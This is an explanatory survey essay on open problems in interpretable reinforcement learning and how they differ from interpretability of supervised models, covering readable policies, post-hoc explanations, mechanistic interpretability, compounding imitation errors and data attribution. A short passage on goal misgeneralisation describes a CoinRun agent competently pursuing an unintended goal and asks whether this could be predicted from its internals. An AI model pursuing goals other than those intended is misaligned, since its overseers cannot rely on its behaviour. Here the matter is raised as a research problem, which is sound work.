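# Open problems in interpretable reinforcement learning, compared with interpretability of supervised models

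## Policies, predictive models and the published lists of open problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation it may meet. Researchers have trained policies that master Go and Atari games, steer robots and simulated cars, and propose treatments for sepsis, epilepsy, HIV and diabetes. Most recent policies are encoded in neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell by reading the parameters why the agent acts as it does.

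Research on interpretable reinforcement learning aims to make policies understandable to people. It takes most of its concepts from work on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples to predict an output from an input. A policy and a supervised model can be the same kind of network, so methods for interpreting supervised models might also work on policies. Most of the open problems concern how far they do.

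### Dosing insulin and predicting blood sugar

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduce reinforcement learning with the example of type 1 diabetes care. A system regulates a patient's blood sugar by injecting insulin. At each time step, it observes the state, a description of the patient's situation consisting of glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. It then chooses an action, the amount of insulin to inject, and receives a reward, a number that is positive if blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise. The patient moves into a new state, and the cycle repeats.

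The policy, usually written $\pi$, determines how an agent acts in each state. It can be deterministic, giving one action, $\pi(s)=a$, or stochastic, giving a probability for each action, $\pi(a\mid s)$.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

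The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is $+1$ in the healthy range and $-1$ outside it, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and only three steps matter. A large dose brings a high reading into range at once but then pushes it too low for two steps, so the return is $1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -0.71$. A smaller dose leaves the reading high for one step and then holds it in range for two, so the return is $-1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71$. The large dose therefore gives a higher first reward but a lower return.

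The Q-function expresses this longer view. It gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

If each dose could lead only to the future just described, $-0.71$ and $0.71$ would be the Q-values of the two doses.

The formal model of the whole task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real tasks often don't meet this condition. For example, an insulin pump has information about only part of the true state when a snack goes unreported. Researchers call such a task a partially observable MDP and refer to observations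 instead of states.

The agent normally starts out knowing neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function, so it has to learn from what happens. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of $Q$ for each state and action. After each dose it forms a target from the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. It then moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that target:

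$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Once the estimates are good, the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate. In large tasks, a neural network replaces the table of estimates, which gives deep reinforcement learning its name. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly so that actions with high returns become more likely.

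The same patient data can also be used to predict the patient's blood sugar an hour from now. An engineer collects past records, each with the patient's data $x_i$ and the reading $y_i$ that followed, and fits a function $f$ that makes the average error over those records small. The reading $y_i$ gives the correct answer for each record, but nobody has marked which doses were correct in the insulin system's data. The system's reward may also come late, and its doses affect which states it encounters next.

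### Three aims under one word

People who work on "interpretability" may be after quite different things, and the insulin system shows how different.

They may want a model that a person can read in the first place. For Rudin and colleagues this is what interpretable machine learning means: the model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make it easier for humans to understand. They write the supervised version as an optimisation problem, which comes to this:

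$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \left[\, C\,\Omega(f) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right]$$

Here $L$ is the error on one record, $\Omega(f)$ is a penalty that grows as the model gets harder to read, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models that meet the interpretability constraint. A constraint might be that $f$ must be a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A penalty might count the tree's leaves, and the constant $C$ sets how much accuracy the modeller will trade for a smaller tree. The natural counterpart for a policy puts expected return where the loss was:

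$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_0\right] - C\,\Omega(\pi) \Big]$$

with $\Pi$ as the class of readable policies. For insulin, the result might be a short tree of thresholds on glucose and recent meals. Rudin and colleagues show a real tree of this kind for a toy task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, which they adapt from work by Silva and colleagues. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip) and the actions are a push to the left or to the right. A plot of the tree's choices against the pole's angle and tip velocity is enough to reveal that the policy does not treat left and right alike.

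Others leave a trained network unchanged and use a separate method to explain its behaviour afterwards. Such a post-hoc explanation could rank the patient data by their influence on one dose, or identify the smallest change in the readings that would have led to a lower dose. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this work to the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", which became more important as networks grew too large to read. Rudin and colleagues distrust the whole approach because an explanation may misdescribe the model and still sound convincing.

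Mechanistic interpretability also starts from the trained network, but studies the computation inside it. Sharkey and colleagues give its guiding question as "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" They describe the work as reverse engineering in three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A researcher studying an insulin-dosing network might look for internal activity that tracks the patient's future glucose, then alter it and see whether the dose changes. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

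The same object can serve more than one of the three aims. For example, an engineer might train a small decision tree to imitate a network that sets insulin doses, a procedure known as distillation. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the tree's role depends on how the engineer then uses it. If the tree replaces the network, it is an interpretable policy, and what matters most is how well it controls blood sugar. If the network keeps setting the doses and the tree only accompanies it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and what matters is how closely it matches the network, including its mistakes. The same tree can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

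Authors do not agree on terminology. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a passive quality of a model, "explainability" for an active procedure, usually post-hoc, and "intelligibility" for both. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, equate interpretability with "intrinsic explainability", which makes it a kind of explainability and not its opposite. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, applies the word "explanation" to both readable policies and post-hoc accounts, and concedes that this is an abuse of language. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) advocate "direct interpretability" for multi-agent systems, meaning post-hoc explanations drawn from the trained models, which is nearly the reverse of Rudin and colleagues' usage. "Mechanistic interpretability" has no single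 meaning either, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge. Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature very difficult to follow even for them.

From here on, an interpretable policy is one whose form, such as a small tree or short program, lets a person follow how it chooses actions. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. "Interpretability" without a qualifier covers all three.

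### Open problems about readable policies

Rudin and colleagues organized their survey around ten "grand challenges". Reinforcement learning is the tenth, after such topics as sparse decision trees, medical scoring systems and neural networks that separate human concepts. They included it because, as far as they knew in 2021, no general method for deep reinforcement learning produced policies that were both interpretable and good. They asked three numbered questions:

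- 10.1: What constraints would lead to an accurate interpretable policy?
- 10.2: Under what assumptions does an interpretable policy exist that is as accurate as the more complicated black box?
- 10.3: Can we simplify or interpret the state space?

"Accurate" is a term from supervised learning. A policy has no correct labels to match, so the word most sensibly means here that the interpretable policy earns about as much return as the black box. If a search finds no good simple policy, the search may have been poor or no such policy may exist. In question 10.2, Rudin and colleagues want to save modellers work with a quick test, run before the search, that shows whether such a policy exists. The idea follows research on the Rashomon set of a supervised problem, which is the set of all models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one. When that set is large, it is more likely to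 contain a simple model.

One example shows how the answers would be used together in practice. An assistive robot in an elderly person's home breaks something or carries out a task in an odd way, and its developer cannot see why. The developer would check that an interpretable policy exists, optimise for it, and put the robot's state into terms a person can read, which would make debugging much faster.

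Glanois and colleagues argue more broadly that the policy, its inputs and any model of transitions and rewards that the agent uses should all be intelligible. Their first open problem is full interpretability, which means achieving all of these at once. Few if any deep methods with high-dimensional inputs do so. The second is performance, specifically whether transparency reduces return or could act as a kind of regularisation that helps a policy generalise. The third is scale, since learning an interpretable policy resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which is computationally hard. The last is evaluation, where they ask for a good metric to decide whether one model is more interpretable than another. When they published the survey in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024, they added research directions on foundation models, including large language models and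 reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Evaluation was the last item for Glanois and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues put it near the centre. Their short paper announced InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in August 2024, and it calls the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the biggest challenge in the field. They group the workshop's questions under four heads:

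- Why learn interpretable policies at all, instead of explaining networks post hoc?
- What is an interpretable policy, and how can one compare a tree with a program?
- How should one learn such policies: by imitating a network, by direct reinforcement learning, or by evolutionary search?
- Which sequential problems can interpretable policies solve, and does every MDP with a readable state have a readable solution?

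Much of this restates Rudin and colleagues. The question about learning methods belongs with 10.1, and the one about readable solutions is a version of 10.2 with the state already dealt with. The demand for a definition is new. Rudin and colleagues hold that interpretability differs between domains, just as performance metrics do, that there may be no single best definition, and that a modeller should choose a measure that helps with the problem at hand. That seems workable for a hospital that has already settled on decision trees and wants a good one. It is less helpful to a researcher who has a twelve-leaf tree and a twenty-line program and wants to know which is easier to follow. Kohler and colleagues say the tools for this comparison are missing.

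### Open problems about explanations

Newer lists have come mainly from researchers who explain agents to users. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with selection ending in 2024, and sorted the methods by what they explain. The review includes 176 works that address a policy as a whole, 90 that address a single action and only 13 that address a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this pattern comes from research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain, so that research explains either one decision or the entire model.

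Saulières ends by listing four needs: metrics, user studies, user interfaces and comparisons between methods. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, only 55 compare their method's explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning, and the same number test their method on users. These needs concern how the field does research more than they concern agents, and Saulières notes that they could apply to explainable AI in general.

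Two documents from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, focus more on what is specific to decisions over time. Baier, Keane and colleagues observe in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of the September 2024 meeting, that research on explanation has largely dealt with the input-output mappings of black-box models. Programs may beat people at Go, they write, but "can they teach us how to play?" The challenges they consider under-researched include explaining whole plans or policies instead of single output labels, and explaining in a conversation that continues over time.

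The same five organisers, Baier, Keane and colleagues, followed up with an overview at the AAAI conference in 2026, *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*. It lists questions that may not arise for a one-off prediction, including how a system can communicate a policy too complex to set out in full, when it should explain itself, given that explaining is also an action it could take, how it should account for events that its model of the world did not include, and how it should explain a change of plan. An insulin system could face all of these questions in a week, while a program that forecasts blood sugar only has to output a number.

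### Open problems about what networks have learned

Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, approached policies from another side. Nanda, in *200 COP in MI*, a sequence of posts that began in December 2022, collected concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability and gave the ninth post to reinforcement learning. It opens with a disclaimer that Nanda's expertise is in language models and that the views in it are "fairly uninformed". Even so, it is the most specific of the lists. The general questions include these:

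- How much do agents model their environment, and how much are they a big bundle of learned heuristics?
- Do they reason explicitly about their future actions, and what would a circuit for that look like? (A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out one computation.)
- Do they have internal representations of goals, and can researchers identify them?
- Do they ever simulate other agents?
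- How does a network reach its solution during training, when the first step of a good plan pays off only if the later steps follow?
- Do the methods and concepts developed on other networks carry over at all?

Twenty-one numbered problems follow, most rated for difficulty. One is to repeat a study that found human chess concepts inside DeepMind's AlphaZero, this time on the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. Several concern goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved it, the agent still played well but went to the old spot. Nanda asks whether someone could predict that failure from the network's internals. Other problems concern how language models trained with human feedback differ internally from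 ordinary ones, whether they contain circuits for longer-term planning, and what their reward models have learned.

None of this calls for a readable policy, and progress on one kind of question may help little with the other. If someone answered Rudin and colleagues' questions for the insulin task and replaced the network with a ten-line rule, the hospital would have the readable policy it needed, but what the network had learned about glucose would remain unknown. Finding the circuit the network uses to forecast glucose would answer the kind of question Nanda poses, but the policy would still be a network that no doctor could work through by hand.

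Nanda expected reinforcement learning systems to be harder to reverse engineer than ordinary networks. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, including Nanda, published a general review of open problems that has no separate section on reinforcement learning. Its headings cover decomposition, validation, monitoring, prediction and government policy.

Of Nanda's problems, 8.19 is the closest to those on the other lists. Nanda proposes training a second, possibly smaller, network to copy a trained agent's outputs, reverse-engineering the copy, and then looking for the same circuits in the original. This is distillation again, but the student is a network and the purpose is to learn about the original agent. Nanda guessed that the copy would be cleaner, because reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs" in a network, circuits that were useful early in training but that the finished agent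 no longer needs.

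## How explaining a policy differs from explaining a prediction

At a single time step, a policy maps an input to an output, just as a classifier does. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explaining policies is very different from explaining predictions, but they concede that the two approaches are "in fact identical" at this level. Researchers have borrowed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, from image classification to explain single actions. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda says that the same kind of reverse-engineering techniques should work on a policy network as on any other network.

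The Markov property strengthens this case. In an MDP, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and a policy without memory takes only that state as input, so earlier events can affect its action only through the state. A full account of the computation from $s$ to $\pi(a\mid s)$ would therefore explain how the network produced that action, just as it would for a classifier that computes $p(y\mid x)$. Anyone who thinks policies need a different kind of explanation has to identify something this account leaves out.

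### Keys, locks and ice

Gajcin and Dusparic propose four candidates:

- States depend on earlier states and actions, whereas supervised learning assumes independent examples.
- The causes of an action may lie in the past or in the expected future.
- An explanation may need goals, plans and competing objectives as well as input features.
- Reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a fixed training set.

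They illustrate the first three with a small gridworld. An agent has to pick up a key of any colour, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. A user asks why the agent moved right.

A one-step explanation would rank the features of the current state that affected the choice, which might include the agent's blue key, the position of the blue lock and the nearby ice. Gajcin and Dusparic give three other explanations: the agent picked up the blue key earlier, it is heading to the blue lock, and it prefers a fast route over a safe one.

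The answer about the past adds the least. A policy without memory can solve this task only if the state records which key the agent holds, so the feature explanation already includes the blue key. It doesn't explain why the agent took the blue key and not a red one, but the user can ask that about the earlier state. The past matters more when the agent observes only part of the state and has to remember which key it took. An explanation then has to cover the network's memory as well as its current input. The same is true of a supervised network that reads a long recording piece by piece.

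A feature explanation of a single step can establish that the agent would have moved left if the lock had been on the left, but not that the agent will go on to reach the lock. Finding that out requires running the policy forward, which takes knowledge of the environment as well as of the network.

Whether the agent should cross the ice also depends on the chance of slipping and the size of the penalty. Neither is an input to the policy, so no ranking of inputs can include them. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each slip. The short route takes 6 steps, two of them on ice, and the detour takes 12. If the chance of slipping is 2% on each icy square, the agent loses $6 + 2 \times 0.02 \times 100 = 10$ points on average by taking the short route, so crossing the ice is right. If the chance is 5%, it loses 16 and the detour is better, even though the grid looks the same.

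Supervised models have a milder version of this problem. A program that screens for cancer may flag doubtful scans because its developers penalised missed tumours more heavily than false alarms, which no one could learn from the scan itself. An agent usually has to balance more things over a longer period. But the gridworld is an illustration rather than an experiment, so researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they contain anything that can properly be called a goal or a plan.

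### How small errors accumulate

A policy's outputs help determine its later inputs. For example, the insulin dose at nine o'clock affects the glucose reading at ten. Every policy $\pi$ therefore has its own state distribution $d_\pi$, which gives how often the agent visits each state when it follows $\pi$. If a hospital replaces its dosing policy with a simpler one, the patients' readings change too, whereas replacing its X-ray classifier doesn't change which X-rays arrive.

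This closed loop is a problem for distillation. Suppose an engineer trains a small tree to imitate a dosing network, using states that the network visits, and the tree gives the wrong dose in 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 100-step episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time also makes at least one mistake in 63% of batches of 100 X-rays, but its mistake on one X-ray has no effect on the others. The tree's wrong dose may push the patient's glucose to a level that the network never let it reach. The tree has no training data at that level, so it may well make another mistake.

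In the worst case, the tree never recovers, and every action after its first error is also wrong. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the network's states, the expected number of wrong actions in $T$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right].$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 37, compared with 1 for the classifier. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it is 4.9, and doubling the episode to 200 steps almost quadruples it to 18.8, whereas a classifier's expected mistakes would only double.

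Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the cost of imitation can grow in this way, with the square of the episode's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the theorem as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the copy. The theorem assumes that episodes last $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\varepsilon$ is the copy's error rate averaged over the states the expert visits. For a deterministic expert, the reasoning is short. The chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the episode is at most $T\varepsilon$, and an episode in which it does so can cost at most $T$ more. The result is a ceiling. Some tasks reach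 it, but many stay far below. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ the bound is 100, which is no better than failing at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the extra cost as at most the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

The copy's extra cost depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the copy's own states. If a wrong dose never adds more than two steps outside the healthy range, $u$ is 2, and the bound falls from 100 to 2 for the same error rate and episode length. Measuring and reducing errors on the copy's own states requires the expert's answers in those states, which the imitation method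 DAgger collects.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the view that plain imitation must do worse over long episodes. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many demonstrations a copy needs. They studied behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the expert's states and actions, with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a copy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. They proved that the number of demonstrations need not grow with episode length if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the policy class contains the expert, and the complexity of that class is controlled (for example, by using the same parameters at every time step). In their tests on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the copies did no worse as episodes got longer.

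The condition that the class contains the expert usually fails when an engineer distils a network into a ten-leaf tree for interpretability, because the tree is usually chosen for being much simpler than the network and so can't represent it exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and gave the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They compared the copy that training produces with the best copy available in the class. Errors again grow with the length of the sequence, and any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can end up worse than the best copy by a factor proportional to that length.

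Not all of this growth comes from the closed loop. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which no output affects any later one, but a single parameter has to serve both a common context and a rare one. Over a long sequence, the rare context builds up such a large logarithmic loss that training fits it at the expense of the common context. They found an efficient algorithm that cuts the worst-case growth from the length of the sequence to its square root, and proved that no efficient algorithm restricted to the same class can do better in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. Their theorems concern simple linear models of binary sequences. A small tree that uses one rule for many different states may face a similar conflict, but these results don't show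 how large the effect would be.

Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, conclude that a local interpretation, which applies to a given state, is less informative for a policy than for a supervised model, because switching to a simpler policy changes which states the agent visits. They add that a simple policy may need a different strategy from the network's, such as crawling instead of running. In that case, imitating the network would be the wrong aim.

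This argument is strong when the simple policy replaces the network and weaker when it is only used to explain the network. In the second case, the states still result from the network's doses, so a tree that matches 99% of those doses describes 99% of them correctly, however long the treatment lasts. But if someone uses the tree to predict the patient's state after 50 of the network's doses, errors can build up just as they do when the tree chooses the doses, because each prediction starts from the state predicted before it.

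### Learning from rewards that come late

Rudin and colleagues point to two difficulties in training. The agent has to collect its own data by exploring, and the reward may come long after the actions that earned it, as when a self-driving car is rewarded only on reaching its destination. They conclude that interpretability is generally harder to achieve in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) also lists delayed reward among the field's special obstacles, along with data that are not independent and the credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward.

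Exploration and delayed rewards make it harder to find a good policy that people can read, but they don't affect how easy that policy is to read. A ten-line dosing rule is equally easy to follow whether an agent learned it over a million simulated days or a doctor wrote it. Delayed rewards do make the rule harder to justify, because the reason for a dose may be an effect that appears hours later. Rudin and colleagues ask whether anyone can design interpretable models whose explanations capture these longer-term effects.

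Nanda also points out that, during training, whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do afterwards. In the gridworld, suppose that fetching a key loses the agent 2 points and opening the lock earns it 10. Early in training, the agent opens the lock only one time in ten after picking up the key, so fetching the key is worth $0.1 \times 10 - 2 = -1$. Later, the agent succeeds nine times in ten, and the same action in the same state is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$. The grid and the rewards are unchanged, but the action's value has risen because the agent's later behaviour has improved.

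When a network learns to forecast blood sugar from old records, the reading that followed each record stays the same however good the forecaster gets. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent estimates $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which changes whenever the policy $\pi$ does. So an explanation of why an action is good has to include what the policy does in other states. For example, a large dose of insulin at breakfast may be right only because the policy gives a small one before lunch.

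### Training data that depend on the learner

The last item on Gajcin and Dusparic's list is the absence of a fixed training set, which many explanation methods for supervised models rely on. Counterfactual explanations, for example, explain a decision by presenting a slightly different input, and they use the training set to judge which inputs are realistic. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest running the finished policy and using the states it visits instead. But if the explanation is that the agent would have acted differently with another goal, they note, the relevant states may be ones that the current policy never reaches.

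Data attribution relies on the training set even more directly. It traces a model's behaviour to individual training records by estimating how the model would have differed without them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that the standard methods assume a fixed dataset. When an agent learns by trial and error, each record changes the policy, which then collects different records.

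Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining one round of training at a time. In each round, the agent first collects a batch of records and then learns from it. Because the data stay fixed while the agent learns, they could adapt a supervised method. They still had no fixed validation set, because the states on which to test a policy depend on the policy, so they used the batch itself instead. In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, the most harmful records were often ones for which the algorithm had mistaken a good action for a bad one or the reverse. Removing harmful records made training more efficient. The method explains how one batch changed the policy, but not how a record from the first round affected the final policy.

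*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that this larger question has two possible meanings. After removing a record's effect on learning, one can either replay all the later data unchanged or let the learner collect new data. With a fixed dataset, the two give the same answer.

In a small example based on Rege's, two ways of measuring a training record's contribution give different results. A learner chooses between two levers. The left lever always pays and the right never does. The learner starts by pulling each with probability 0.5, and when a lever pays, it adds $0.5/p$ to that lever's log-odds, where $p$ was the probability of pulling it. It pulls left in both rounds, which raises the probability of left to 0.73 and then to 0.84. Replaying the same second pull without the first update gives 0.73, so the first record seems to have contributed 0.11. If the learner instead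 chooses its second pull afresh, the final probability of left averages 0.81 with the first update and 0.62 without it. By this measure the first record contributed about 0.2, because it also made a second win more likely.

Rege gives another case in which the two answers have opposite signs, so a record appears harmful under one and helpful under the other. Rege also proves that replaying old data can't in general recover the answer for a learner that collects new data. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution across many rounds of training, but it starts from the same difficulty, that one record can affect later updates and, through them, the data the agent later collects.

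### Differences of kind and of degree

Three of these are differences of kind, because each either holds or doesn't. A policy's outputs affect its later inputs, the right target for an action depends on the agent's later actions, and the learner's choices affect its training data. The others are differences of degree: how late the reward comes, how many objectives compete, and how fast errors accumulate. All three also occur to some extent with many supervised models.

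The three differences of kind don't always occur together, as some borderline cases show.

| Setting | Outputs affect later inputs | Target depends on later actions | Learner affects its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting blood sugar from old records | No | No | No |
| Contextual bandit | No | No | Yes |
| Text generation by a supervised language model | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning from fixed data | Yes | Yes | No |
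| Reinforcement learning by trial and error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learning problem without a sequence. For example, a clinic sees a new patient, chooses one treatment and observes the result, and its choice has no effect on who comes next. Unlike in the gridworld, explaining a choice doesn't require explaining its effect on future states, so it is very close to explaining a prediction. A tree that copies the clinic's policy with 1% errors sees the same patients as the original and makes one mistake per hundred patients on average. The data still depend on the learner, because the clinic never finds out how the treatments it didn't choose would have worked. However, Rege shows that reweighting the logged data can recover a record's full influence if the learner affects future data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are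 known, and the logs contain enough of the relevant actions.

A language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a supervised model by any usual definition. When it generates text, however, each token becomes part of the input for the next. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this as a decision process without rewards, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text. In this framework, next-token training is a special case of behaviour cloning. The closed loop therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning, and an early mistake in a generated answer can lead to later ones. In simplified text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that a copy's performance was largely independent of length, although these results were less clear-cut than those for the walker and the game. The other two differences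 are absent, because the training text doesn't change as the model improves and the correct next token in it stays correct. Explaining a whole generated answer therefore involves some of the problems of explaining a policy, even if the model was trained without rewards.

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy is learned from a fixed dataset, which Gajcin and Dusparic found missing elsewhere. If an insulin agent learns from hospital records, for example, an engineer can ask which records led to a given dose. Researchers usually attribute decisions to trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in the data, rather than to single records. As *TREX* (2026) describes, they train further policies without certain trajectories and attribute any change in behaviour to the omitted ones. A reproducibility study of one such method, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), covers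 a gridworld, three Atari games and a simulated running robot, and measures how often each cluster of trajectories is responsible for a decision. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) object that a long trajectory may contain several distinct behaviours, so they attribute actions to shorter segments.

Even with fixed data, the value of a dose depends on the later doses the new policy would give, which may differ from the doctors'. The closed loop also returns once the policy starts treating patients. If it prescribes larger doses than the doctors did, patients may develop glucose levels that are not in the records, and the engineer will have no similar trajectory to help explain what the policy does at those levels.

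## What makes a policy interpretable and how to measure it

Deciding whether a tree is easier to follow than a program requires a definition of interpretability. Researchers who compare supervised models often start from the definitions in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton deliberately excluded reinforcement learning, so the definitions need some adapting to fit policies.

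### Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For a policy, the input is a state and the output is an action. A nurse simulates a dosing tree by comparing the patient's readings with successive thresholds until a leaf gives the dose. Lipton distinguishes the work needed for one answer from the size of the whole model, because a tree's size can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A regulator who has to approve the tree must read every path, not just the one the nurse follows for a patient.

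A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. A branch that tests whether glucose is above 10 mmol/L meets this condition, but a branch that tests an unlabeled activation in a neural network doesn't. Lipton warns against relying too much on parts that seem meaningful. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or infancy. Similarly, the weight on exercise in a linear dosing policy could change sign if recent meals were added as an input.

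Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear regression provably reaches a unique solution. Q-learning with a table also provably converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably. However, the proof doesn't hold in general when a neural network replaces the table.

Training can produce a policy that is easy to read but wrong. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2019) analysed a four-state task and a tree with a single threshold, whose correct value is 2.5. The Q-learning updates cancelled out at five thresholds, only one of them correct, whereas the policy-gradient updates cancelled out only at about 2.465. The tree is equally easy to read at all five thresholds, so its readability doesn't show that training found the right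 one.

Glanois and colleagues, in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, apply these definitions separately to a reinforcement learning system's inputs, its models of rewards and transitions, and its decision-making. They see little point in applying them to the system as a whole. For example, a system might have unreadable inputs but a reward function and a policy that a person can simulate.

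A tree in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) is an example of this mixture. They trained agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, used a neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers, and fitted a tree to the agents' actions. In one state, the tree gives action 7 because feature 13 is 6.81 (above 0.81), feature 7 is 0 (below 1.97), and feature 11 is 11.71 (below 20.08). Anyone can follow these comparisons, but nobody knows what the features stand for. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put the path into words, it only restated the comparisons. They also fitted a tree for LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft and the inputs are physical quantities. The first branch of that tree tests the vertical velocity, so a reader can at least tell what the agent is reacting to.

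### A very deep tree and a very small network

Lipton disputes the common generalization that decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are opaque, and a small calculation supports him. A full tree that is 20 levels deep has $2^{20}$, or about a million, leaves, which would fill some 21,000 pages at 50 leaves a page. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and three possible actions has only 21 parameters, which fit on an index card.

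However, most people would work out the action in a single state faster with the tree, which needs 20 comparisons, than with the network, which needs 15 multiplications, 15 additions and a few comparisons. The network's 21 numbers may also mean nothing individually, so it can be simulatable without being decomposable.

In practice, trees become hard to read long before they reach a million leaves. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a tree for the pole-balancing task CartPole that has only four paths and is easy to follow. The tree for a harder version, CartPoleSwingup, has 29 nodes, which the paper calls "possibly too large to interpret exactly". A reader can still pick out parts of it, such as two branches that mirror each other.

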